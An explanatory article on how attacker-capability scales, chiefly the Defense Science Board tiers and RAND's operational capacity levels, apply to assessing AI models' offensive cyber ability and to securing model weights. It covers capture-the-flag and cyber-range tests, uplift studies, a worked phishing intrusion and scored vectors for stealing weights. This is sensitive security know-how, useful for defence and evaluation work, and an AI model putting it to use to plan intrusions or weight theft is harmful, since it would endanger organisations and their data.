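# Attacker capability tiers and the choice of targets for AI cyber assessments

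## What is an attacker tier, and why would an AI assessment use one?

Security analysts group the people and organisations that attack computer networks into ranked tiers, based on their skill, money, available time and the access they can get. Most scales range from individuals who run tools that somebody else wrote to states that can keep a large team on one target for years and support it with spies. The best-known scales are the six tiers that the US Defense Science Board published in 2013 and the five levels of operational capacity that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. Defenders use such scales to decide how much protection a network needs. AI developers and government testers have started to use them as well, to judge how much an AI model's hacking ability matters.

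Suppose a tester gives a model a practice computer to break into, and the model succeeds. Whether that is worrying depends on who could already have done it without the model, which the test result doesn't show. If any competent student could have, the model has changed little, but if only a few specialists could have and anyone can now rent the model, it may have changed a great deal.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make the same point using risk analysis in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimate the yearly damage from a type of attack from four quantities: how many attackers try it, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. A test score is evidence about all four but not a direct measure of any of them, and how much it shifts each estimate depends partly on who is attacking.

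### Tier and motive

A tier describes what an attacker can do. The attacker's goal, such as stealing secrets, collecting a ransom or publicizing a cause, is a separate matter, though people often confuse the two and use "nation-state" to mean "skilled". Formats for exchanging threat data separate them. For example, *STIX2.0 Draft1 Objects*, an early draft of one such format from the standards body OASIS, has one vocabulary for motivation and others for resources and sophistication.

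A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed, and an exploit is the code or method that turns a flaw into access. Zero-day exploits used to be a fair sign of a rich and patient attacker. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. Of those that Google's analysts could attribute, espionage groups linked to China used at least ten, and groups that were probably or certainly after money used nine. Commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, accounted for more than traditional state espionage groups did. One Russian group on Google's list has carried out both espionage and crime for profit, so its motive changes while its ability presumably stays the same.

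A spyware company's customer needs a large budget but not much expertise, which is a good reason for a scale to measure both money and skill. Skill may also be losing some of its value as a measure of risk. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, the AI developer Anthropic concluded that orchestration, roughly the ability to coordinate the parts of an operation, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does.

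### The seven phases of an intrusion

An intrusion is a sequence of different jobs, and an attacker who is good at one may be poor at the next. The usual way to divide the sequence is the "kill chain" from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The term comes from American military targeting doctrine, where it describes a process that fails if any one link fails.

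1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies possible targets and picks some. Here the attacker had chosen five recipients and copied a genuine nomination form from the website of a professional institute for aerospace engineers.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines an exploit with a program for remote access and packs them into something that will reach the target. The package in this case was a PDF file that contained the form and, out of sight, a backdoor.
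3. Delivery: the package travels to the target. It came as an attachment to an email about an upcoming conference, under the name of a real employee of the institute.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code starts to run. Opening the file would have triggered a flaw in Adobe's PDF software.
5. Installation: the backdoor settles on the machine so that the attacker can return. The user would have seen only the harmless form.
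6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts a server that the attacker runs, and a human operator can then give it orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the whole exercise was for, such as copying files, destroying data or moving on to other machines. In March 2009 this never happened, because the company's defenders blocked the attempt.

The same attacker tried again the next day with much the same package, and a third time on 23 March. The third email carried a PowerPoint file with an exploit for a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and fixed it in May. The attempt still failed because the attacker had reused the backdoor from the earlier emails and sent the message through an internet address that the defenders had already seen. An attacker's best exploit is therefore not a reliable guide to its tier on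 its own.

The first email also used a zero-day in the sense given above, because Adobe had published a notice about the PDF flaw on 19 February 2009 but did not release a fix until 10 March. Hutchins and colleagues, however, use the term only for the PowerPoint flaw. The difference between the two flaws matters when ranking attackers, because anyone can read about a published flaw, whereas finding an unknown one can take an expert months.

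MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real attackers behave, breaks the seven phases into narrower goals and lists the methods attackers use to achieve them. The edition for company networks in MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) has 15 goals ("tactics"), 227 methods ("techniques") and 479 sub-techniques.

The phases of an attack take different amounts of labour and money, and a phase cost profile shows how the total divides among them. Imagine an attack that takes a hundred working days, of which sixty go into weaponization and one into writing the email. A model that writes the email in a minute saves the attacker one per cent of the work, while a model that halves the time for weaponization saves thirty per cent, even if it looks less impressive in a demonstration. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) build Google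 DeepMind's approach on this idea and argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could drastically reduce the labour and money needed for phases that have so far been slow, expensive or dependent on rare expertise.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than without it. Even a very capable model can give little uplift to an attacker who already had the same abilities.

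Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two forms of uplift: capability uplift, which lets an attacker do something it could not do before, and throughput uplift, which lets an attacker do more of what it could already do, or do it faster. Murray and colleagues instead divide uplift into a higher chance of success per attack, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack bigger or better-defended victims. Their second category is close to throughput uplift and their third is close to capability uplift. A higher chance of success could be either, because an increase from 0% to 50% means a new ability, while an increase from 80% to 90% mostly means fewer failed attempts.

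Evaluators also need to define "without AI" carefully. Murray and colleagues' baseline is an attacker who uses little or no AI. Some experiments let the comparison group use search engines and other ordinary tools. An evaluator interested in one new model might reasonably compare it with the models attackers can already get, and would then usually find a smaller difference.

### Three forms of test

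Testers mostly measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag tasks. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a practice system, and the model has to find it or break in to reach it. In the tests that Rodriguez and colleagues ran, the model received a goal, a description of the system and a set of tools. It could run one command in each of thirty turns, and it passed if it found the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, grades its tasks by the experience a human would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

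Such tasks are easy to repeat and mark, but in some ways they overstate the model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that the tester tells the model exactly what to look for, which nobody does for a real intruder, and that the model's training data may have included published solutions. Scores also depend on each tester's tools and prompts, so results from two developers may not be comparable.

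A cyber range is a simulated network in which a person or an AI agent attempts an attack of many steps, each building on the last. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about twenty machines. The attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about twenty hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI reported that in 2026 a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both, succeeding in six of ten attempts on the company network and three of ten on the industrial one. These simulated networks have no active defenders, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Success is therefore much better evidence that an agent can attack weakly defended networks than that it can attack the well-guarded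 ones that top-tier attackers tend to want.

Unlike these two tests, a human uplift study involves an attacker. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare their results. It is the only one of the three that measures uplift directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study, run at RAND for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave three chains of hacking challenges to 157 people, from novices to technically trained participants, and half of the participants had access to leading AI models. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains, and most of the differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance.

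These studies are slow, and models improve in the meantime. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. So RAND's first study soundly measured what 2025 chatbots did for its participants, but it was a poor guide to what the same people could do a few months later.

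### One score, two attackers

Mythos Preview also took AISI's graded tasks, and the technology news site The Decoder reported a score of about 73% on the expert-level ones. Suppose an amateur and a state team both get hold of the model. The amateur could solve none of these tasks alone. If the model works without much guidance, the amateur goes from 0% to something near 73%, which is a large capability uplift. The state team employs people with more than ten years of experience, and suppose they can solve every task given enough time. The model then doesn't enable them to solve any more tasks. It may save them time, which would be throughput uplift, but the percentage of tasks solved does not measure time saved.

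The condition about guidance matters because RAND's participants got stuck in 2025 even with capable models. A model's high score when tested alone may therefore not carry over to a beginner who has to guide it. Agents have weakened this objection, but it still holds, at least for attacks that are longer and messier than a practice challenge.

A test can also understate a model's risk. A model that reliably does the first half of a difficult piece of vulnerability research but never finishes it scores zero on a pass-or-fail task. Half an exploit would be useless to an amateur, but it might save a state team weeks. An evaluator who considered only amateurs would call the model harmless, which is correct for amateurs but overlooks the help it might give a state team.

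Two questions need answers before anyone can read a score as a measure of danger. The first is which phases of an intrusion are hard enough to hold back attackers at each tier. The second is whether a test of an AI model should focus on how much the model helps one chosen tier, or whether that would hide too much about the others.

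## How does the Defense Science Board's six-tier scale work?

The six-tier scale comes from the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). In May 2011, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Lynn asked the board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, how well American military systems would hold up under cyber attack and how the Pentagon could measure this. His request did not concern AI testing. A task force of 24 people studied the question for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings.

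The task force concluded that the United States could not rely on its critical computer systems in a fight with an opponent who combined hacking with all its other military and intelligence powers. It looked for a metric that would predict how secure a given system was, but found none. Ranking the attackers gave it another way to decide what to defend and how. In *Defense Science Board Report on Advanced Cyber Threats*, the homeland security consultant Paul Rosenzweig (2013) complained that much analysis of cyber threats was "episodic and anecdotal". He welcomed the report as an improvement and listed the tiers among its parts of longer-term interest.

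### Known, new and created vulnerabilities

The scale groups attackers by what they can do with vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let an attacker into a system. Attackers in Tiers I and II exploit vulnerabilities that are already public. Those in Tiers III and IV can discover new ones. Those in Tiers V and VI can create vulnerabilities, even in systems that are otherwise well protected.

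Attackers discover a flaw when they notice a programmer's mistake before the vendor does. They create one when they deliberately alter a product during design, in the factory or on the way to the customer. A vendor can find and fix mistakes by searching its own code, but deliberate alterations are much harder to find because attackers design them to pass inspection.

The Defense Science Board defines the tiers and illustrates most of them as follows.

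| Tier | The attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Relies on other people for the malicious code, the means of delivery and the plan, and uses known exploits | Phishing: an email from an unknown source that contains malicious code |
| II | Has more experience and can build its own tools, but from publicly known vulnerabilities | Spear-phishing: a malicious attachment that seems to come from somebody the victim knows |
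| III | Discovers and uses unknown malicious code, is good at hiding it deep in an operating system, and steals data from executives and other key people to sell | |
| IV | Works in an organised, well-funded team, criminal or state, that discovers new vulnerabilities and develops exploits for them | The Flame virus, so complex that it probably took a professional team to write |
| V | Is a state that tampers with commercial products or services during design, manufacture or supply | Modified hardware, as in Project GUNMAN |
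| VI | Is a state that combines hacking with all its military and intelligence powers, and can do so at scale | Also Project GUNMAN |

The task force pictured the tiers as a pyramid, with a vast number of parties at the bottom and a few states, such as the United States, China and Russia, at the top. It gave each tier a nominal sum for the investment an attacker needs to operate at that level, not the price of one attack. Ready-made attack kits cost between $40 and $4,000 at the time, while attackers in the top two tiers could spend billions of dollars and several years. In *Operating in a Cyber Contested Environment*, the Pentagon official John Garstka (2019) puts exploiting known vulnerabilities at tens of dollars, discovering unknown ones at millions and creating them at billions. If those figures are even roughly right, the required investment rises about 100,000-fold from exploiting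 known vulnerabilities to discovering unknown ones, and about 1,000-fold from discovering vulnerabilities to creating them.

Garstka's slides use a later scale of four tiers, with Tier IV at the top. "Tier IV" in a Pentagon document may therefore mean either a team that finds new flaws or a state that creates them, so readers have to check which scale the document uses.

The original definitions are also inconsistent about Tier II. The task force's summary places it with the users of known vulnerabilities. The chapter on the threat reserves the lowest class for people who rely on others for their code, and groups those who build their own tools for known flaws with those who discover new ones, which puts Tier II in the middle class. Later users of the scale have mostly followed the summary, as does the rest of this account. The definition of Tier III also includes a motive, because it describes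 thieves who sell what they steal to other criminals. A group with the same skill that stole for a government would fit the tier's abilities but not its wording.

### Sixteen typewriters

Project GUNMAN was the American name for a Soviet operation to bug IBM Selectric typewriters. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen bugged typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. The Soviets had replaced a support bar inside each machine with a device that looked the same from the outside and sent nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. They had to create this vulnerability because no flaw in the original typewriter would have given them the keystrokes.

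The operation took more than good engineering. Soviet officials had free access to the machines at customs checkpoints, where they inserted the devices. It also helped that the Soviets had long planted microphones in American buildings, because the Americans had come to assume that they used nothing else. The Defense Science Board treats this kind of combination of engineering, spies and physical access as the mark of a "full spectrum" attacker.

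Finding the device also took a lot of work. The United States learned of the operation only because an allied intelligence service tipped it off, and then needed several months to recover the equipment and find the device. About 25 engineers from the National Security Agency worked six days a week with X-ray equipment. When they saw something odd, they first debated whether IBM had added memory circuits. Circuits then were simple by later standards. By 2013 a complex chip had more than two billion transistors, and the task force thought an attacker could very feasibly hide a hostile alteration in one that would stay inactive until a chosen event triggered it.

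### Why strong attackers use weak methods

The Defense Science Board observed that high-tier attackers use the lowest-tier method that will achieve their aim. A state that can bug a typewriter, for example, will still send a phishing email if the email is likely to work. Using simpler methods lets these attackers hide among low-tier activity and avoid exposing their best techniques, which they may want for a harder target.

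Attackers would often need only methods from Tiers I and II. The Pentagon's red teams, which play the enemy in tests and exercises, invariably got into its networks with such methods. These small teams had a few days and used tools that anyone could download. They typically disrupted the mission so badly that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion.

The tiers rank attackers by what they can do. The task force treated the consequences of an attack as a separate part of the risk, alongside the threat and the vulnerability. In The CyberWire's *The global threat landscape*, an account of a conference panel, Dennis McCallam of the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman presents the tiers as running from nuisances to existential threats, and Garstka's slides use the same two labels. The red teams' success is also a reason to distrust this popular reading, since a Tier II attack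 on a poorly maintained military network could be far worse than a nuisance.

A middle-tier organisation, such as a criminal gang or a private company, may also gain access to higher-tier capabilities when a government uses it as a proxy. The task force expected this especially in countries that separate the state from business and society less strictly than the United States does. It admitted that such arrangements blur the boundaries between its tiers.

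Tier VI differs from Tier V mainly in how many operations a state can run at once. The task force wrote that one might argue Tier VI methods could compromise almost any target given enough time, but each such operation is complex, slow and expensive. A Tier VI state has the money, people and equipment to run many of them. GUNMAN alone therefore can't settle the Soviet Union's tier, because one operation doesn't show how many others the state could have run at the same time. The task force itself cites GUNMAN as an example of Tiers V and VI in one place and of Tier VI in another.

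### Ranking the technique or ranking the attacker

An analyst can use the scale to rank either a technique or an attacker. A phishing email is a Tier I technique whoever sends it, but a major intelligence service that sends one is still a Tier VI attacker, because attackers are ranked by everything they could do. The task force mixes the two uses, since its definitions describe practitioners, teams and states, while most of its examples are techniques or pieces of software.

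The two rankings can differ because attackers don't always use their best methods. The attacker whom Lockheed Martin blocked in March 2009 began with spear-phishing, a Tier II method, but its third email carried an exploit for an unknown flaw, which belongs to Tiers III and IV. The attacker had presumably not become more capable in the meantime, but switched to a better method after meeting resistance.

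So the technique an analyst sees depends on the target as well as the attacker. On a weakly defended network, a student and a state may look the same. A simple technique is almost no evidence that the attacker is weak, and a year of phishing doesn't rule out interest from a capable state.

A sophisticated technique is better evidence, since somebody must have been able to develop it, but that person may not be the attacker. A proxy may have borrowed the method from a government, and the Defense Science Board notes that low-tier attackers can use very sophisticated tools once others have developed and exposed them. Attackers can also buy tools. The scale has no obvious place for a spyware company's customer, who uses unpublished flaws, as attackers in Tiers III and IV do, but relies on others for the code, as those in Tier I do.

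Ranking an attacker requires evidence from outside the attack, such as the attacker's budget, staff, number of current operations and links to an intelligence service. This information is often secret or based on guesswork. RAND's later levels avoid part of this difficulty by ranking the operation instead.

### A different defence for each class

The Pentagon's defences depend on both rankings. For Tiers I and II, the Defense Science Board prescribed ordinary good practice: minimum security standards for every network, automatic maintenance, and monitoring that detects break-ins. It thought this was sufficient if the Pentagon carried it out properly. Closing known holes is not enough against Tiers III and IV, because the attacker may use an unknown one. The task force therefore added measures such as consequence management, which limits and repairs the damage after a successful attack.

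The task force thought a full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible, and relied on deterrence instead. A threat of retaliation is credible only if the forces that would carry it out can survive the attack. The task force therefore wanted the Pentagon to protect its nuclear forces and a small selection of conventional ones (for example, 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds) to the highest standard, and to keep these separate from everything else. It considered protecting every military system this way neither feasible nor affordable. It also called for more intelligence on foreign organisations that develop cyber weapons, since GUNMAN had been discovered through a tip rather than an inspection.

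A software fix works equally well against an amateur and against a state that is trying its cheapest tool first, so good practice against the lower tiers also forces the upper ones to spend more and reveal more. Deterrence depends on the attacker rather than the technique. The task force expected it to hold against states with the abilities of Tiers V and VI because there were only a few of them, they had much to lose, and the United States was confident that it could tell who was behind an attack grave enough to threaten the country. The task force did not expect to deter terrorist groups or lone individuals, so it wanted good defences against them.

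### When a beginner can find a new flaw

Tier I attackers are defined as those who rely on others for their code and use known exploits. In 2013 these two conditions usually went together, because a tool that had reached amateurs had generally been in use long enough for defenders to learn of the flaw it exploited. Now that AI models can find unknown flaws, an attacker can meet the first condition without the second. Someone with Tier I skill who depends on a model for the code and the plan might attack through a new vulnerability, which would be a Tier III or IV technique.

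The boundary between Tiers II and III still separates two kinds of flaw, but it is becoming a poor guide to the attackers on either side. If an evaluator reports that a model "reaches Tier III", a reader should ask whether the model can carry out one technique from that tier or whether it gives its user everything else such an attacker has. An experienced group also knows which targets are worth attacking, how to stay hidden and how to turn stolen data into money. Evaluators can score these things separately, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) does for people who might misuse AI, using six attributes with a total of 29 tiers.

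The boundary between discovering flaws and creating them looks firmer, at least where creating one requires access to a customs post or a chip factory, but it may be weaker in software. The Defense Science Board listed open-source components, which outside parties write and maintain, among the reasons modern systems are vulnerable. An outsider can propose a change to many such projects without a spy or a factory, and a model that writes convincing code could make a harmful change easier to disguise. Getting the change past the project's maintainers would still take some skill or luck.

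The prescribed defences are under more strain at the lower boundary. Good practice was supposed to be enough against the many attackers at the bottom because they used flaws that defenders could already have fixed. If many of them acquire new flaws, the Pentagon would need its more expensive measures for Tiers III and IV against far more attackers, including the individuals it never expected to deter. Defenders can use the same models to search their own software first. How much that helps depends on whether they can fix what they find, and get the fixes installed, before attackers find the same flaws.

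## How do RAND's operational capacity levels work?

The Defense Science Board ranked attackers so that the Pentagon could decide how to protect its forces. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) ranks them for a similar purpose, but to protect a single asset, the weights of an AI model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so theft would save an attacker nearly all the expense.

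Several AI companies had by then promised to protect their models in proportion to the danger they posed. The companies often defined that protection by the attackers it had to stop, but had not settled which security measures would stop them. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The researchers began with a scale of attackers and used it to work out the defences.

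### The five levels

RAND defines each level of operational capacity (OC) by comparison with a team of a certain size and skill.

| Level and title | People | Time | Budget, up to | Existing infrastructure | Prior access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal | None |
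| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | $1 million | Major | None for outsiders, significant for insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Not specified |
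| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level, plus the same kinds of state resources | Built up over decades |

The figures are rough upper limits, and RAND describes the levels as thresholds on a continuum. The budget covers one operation and excludes tools and servers the attacker already had. It comes to about $100,000 per person at both OC3 and OC4, even though the OC4 team works longer. An OC4 operation's advantage over a criminal gang therefore comes less from money per person than from its size, its range of professions and the state behind it.

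### One state, several levels

The levels rank operations, so the same attacker can appear at more than one level. RAND puts an experienced hacker's completely untargeted attack in OC1, alongside the efforts of hobbyists. A capable group's low-priority attacks belong in OC2, even if its most serious ones reach OC3. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for the few operations they care about most.

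RAND's scale, unlike the Defense Science Board's, therefore lets an analyst place the bugged typewriter operation without knowing how many others the Soviet Union could run at once. The analyst still has to find out which people and resources an operation used, which is hard when, for example, the victim of an OC4 operation sees only a phishing email.

Each level is defined to include all the capabilities of the levels below it. A defender who can stop OC4 operations should therefore also be able to stop OC1 to OC3. This lets defenders add defences level by level. Real attackers don't always fit neatly into one level, since one may have plenty of money but little skill, and another may have access but no money. RAND acknowledges that its single scale is a simplification, and advises defenders to pick the level that fits best and then adjust for the differences.

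The definition of a level also takes precedence over its title, which is only an example of who might run such an operation. If a government office gives one capable person $10,000, a few weeks and no other help, the operation belongs in OC2 even though a state is paying for it, so "OC4" is not another word for "state".

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories, and many, such as bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover, have little to do with hacking. RAND included a vector if its researchers found a real case of its use. It also included some that most of the experts who commented thought were immature but likely, and a few because several experts vouched that secret cases existed.

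The experts then helped score each vector for each level. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The imagined victim was an average technology company with only the security products and practices available to everyone. If a vector consisted of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the victim had that defence.

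An attack counted as a success if it made real progress towards the weights, even if the attacker needed further steps to steal them. Running code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions did not count. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks. This presumably explains why military takeover scores only 1 at OC4, where some institutions could probably call on soldiers but very few would send them to seize an AI company.

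A selection of the scores shows how differently the vectors behave:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that has a fix the victim has not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Discovering a single zero-day and using it | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having access to large numbers of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
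| Bribing employees or gaining their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND treats any score above 1 as feasible. By that standard, 10 of the 38 vectors are feasible for OC1 operations, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is from OC2, a lone professional, to OC3, a team or an insider.

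RAND itself draws attention to the next boundary. It counts eight vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table actually has nine that fit this description. The number is eight only if the score at OC4 itself has to be above 1, which excludes military takeover. The other eight are:

- planting backdoors in the algorithms, protocols or products that control access
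- extracting a model through its normal interface
- side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals that a machine leaks, such as radio emissions
- evading physical access controls
- penetrating hardware security
- armed break-in
- getting an agent hired
- using leverage over the organisation.

Most of these depend on people, buildings or equipment. A model that writes exploits would be little direct help to a gang that has to get past a guard. AI therefore looks less able to help attackers move from OC3 to OC4 than to help them cross the lower boundaries, where the ability to find a zero-day is one difference between an amateur and a professional team.

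"Infeasible" is a strong word for a score of 1, however, because that score covers chances of success of up to 20%. If ten gangs each try a vector independently with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. RAND also notes that many attempts raise the overall likelihood of a success.

### Where the experts disagreed

RAND based each score on what it calls the "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than a strict average. Experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then showed them tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND disregarded claims that known cases contradicted.

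The experts largely agreed about digital break-ins and about what OC1 to OC3 operations can do. They disagreed far more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical access, supply chains and spies. Their answers differed especially on side-channel attacks and access to zero-days at scale. Their main point of agreement about attacks specific to AI systems was that nobody knew how feasible these were.

Seven of the nine vectors that separate OC3 from the levels above belong to the categories in dispute, so the evidence for that boundary is weaker than it looks in the table. Secrecy is probably part of the reason, since many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on detected attacks would therefore be too low. Estimates based on an attack's full cost would also be too low, because a state that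 already owns the tools pays much less to use them again.

RAND also defines the scores in two conflicting ways. In a note to the table, a score is the chance that an arbitrary actor at a given level would succeed, but in the accompanying explanation, it is the chance for the actor at that level most capable of the attack. The difference matters most at OC3, where the actors have least in common.

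### Why OC3 mixes insiders, criminals and terrorists

OC3 covers well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND groups them together because defending robustly against any of them takes a similar level of investment. The measures needed overlap only partly, so the recommended defences cover both insiders and outside groups.

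OC3 attackers take a similar amount of effort to defend against, but they don't all have the same abilities. For example, the score for direct physical access to sensitive systems rises from 1 at OC2 to 3 at OC3, which probably fits an employee with a badge better than a ransomware gang on another continent. The gang is a better fit for the OC3 score of 4 for finding zero-days. Quite possibly no single attacker can do everything in the OC3 column.

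RAND's OC3 level includes both insiders and criminal gangs. This grouping works for a defender who wants to stop both, but it makes uplift harder to measure. A senior researcher at an AI company may have access to the weights but not know how to get them out unnoticed, while a gang may have the skills but lack the access. A model that writes good exploits might give the researcher a new ability but only save the gang some time. A single figure for "uplift to OC3" would hide that difference, so an evaluator would need to specify which kind of attacker it describes.

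### From attackers to defences

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the operations each should stop. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart OC3 operations. SL5 offers weaker assurance against OC5 operations, since it requires only a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them.

RAND uses the vector scores to help decide which measures belong at which level. A defence against a vector goes into the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. Bribery scores 1 at OC1 and OC2 but 4 at OC3, so defences against it start at SL3, where RAND introduces a programme to detect insider threats. SL2 does not address insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

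The researchers used the rule as a starting point, then adjusted the lists with the experts. They added requirements that don't follow from any single attack vector, such as independent layers of security in case one fails. SL3 requires two of these layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. SL5 also requires weights not in production use to stay on a completely isolated network.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national programme to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the level into a standard for data centres.

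Checking whether a system has reached a given level is hard because RAND quantifies the attacker's capacity but not the word "likely". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, makes this criticism and calls for explicit probabilities. Without them, a company could claim SL2 for a system that stops 60% of OC2 operations or for one that stops 99%. The vector scores can't supply this probability because they cover single steps against a company with basic security, not whole operations against a company that has adopted the measures.

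### The 2026 extension to research secrets

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later applied the scale to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Unlike weights, which fill terabytes of storage and can stay on a few guarded servers, a research idea may fit into a short conversation, and copies of it exist in code, documents and people's heads.

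The report reprints the five OC definitions unchanged, including the budgets. It lists 44 attack vectors and describes 38 as inherited and six as new. The new ones include reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, drawing information out of a researcher in conversation and learning secrets from former employees. The inherited vectors do not exactly match the 2024 list. For instance, access to zero-days at scale no longer has its own entry.

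Each OC level also has a matching security level for insights, the ideas behind an organisation's models. An organisation first protects its models to a suitable level and then adds measures for insights, mainly compartmentalisation, which divides knowledge so that few people or computers hold all of it. It may protect weights to level 4 and insights only to level 2, for example, if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

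The scores came from 20 experts RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that attacks through the software supply chain, such as tampering with open-source components, scored highly at every level, including OC1. The closest vector in the 2024 table, attacks through outside code that the victim builds into its own, scored only 1 at OC1.

This is not a reliable measure of how much stronger amateurs had become in a year, because several other things had changed. The thieves were after a different asset, which the victim keeps in many more places. A different, smaller group of experts gave the ratings. The researchers also describe collecting yes-or-no ratings and converting the totals to a five-point scale. If so, a middling score may mean that the experts disagreed, not that an attack has an even chance of working.

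### No estimate of what AI adds

The scores describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND marked seven of the 38 vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI systems. It did not mark zero-day discovery, which AI models can now do.

More importantly, none of the scores compares an attacker who uses AI with the same attacker without it. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model mainly needs that comparison, while a company choosing its defences doesn't, because it has to stop the attack whether or not a model helped. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly powerful, but the scale has no figure for how much. As recently as May 2026, Aguirre and colleagues described a significant gap in knowledge about how the risks of AI-enabled attacks are distributed across attackers.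 Researchers who use the OC levels in models of AI risk therefore have to add their own estimates of uplift.

AI also makes the definitions harder to apply. In 2024 an operation's staff and budget were a fair guide to what it could do. By April 2026 an AI agent could solve RAND's chains of hacking challenges for less than $20, so OC1's limit of $1,000 buys a lot of machine labour. Suppose an amateur spends $1,000 on agents that work as well as ten professionals. One evaluator could reasonably place the operation in OC1 because of its staff and budget. But RAND's wording compares an operation's capability with that of a team, so another evaluator could reasonably choose OC3, at least if the amateur can also make up for the infrastructure that an OC3 team already has.

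Scoring every vector twice, once with a given model and once without, could fill the gap for amateurs (OC1) but would work much less well for the most capable attackers (OC5). If a model raised OC1's score for finding zero-days from 1 to 3, it would have given amateurs an ability they mostly lacked. At OC5, 20 of the 38 vectors already score 5, the maximum. A model that let a state run the same attacks in half the time, or against twice as many targets, would leave all 20 scores unchanged.

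## Can one scale rank every attacker?

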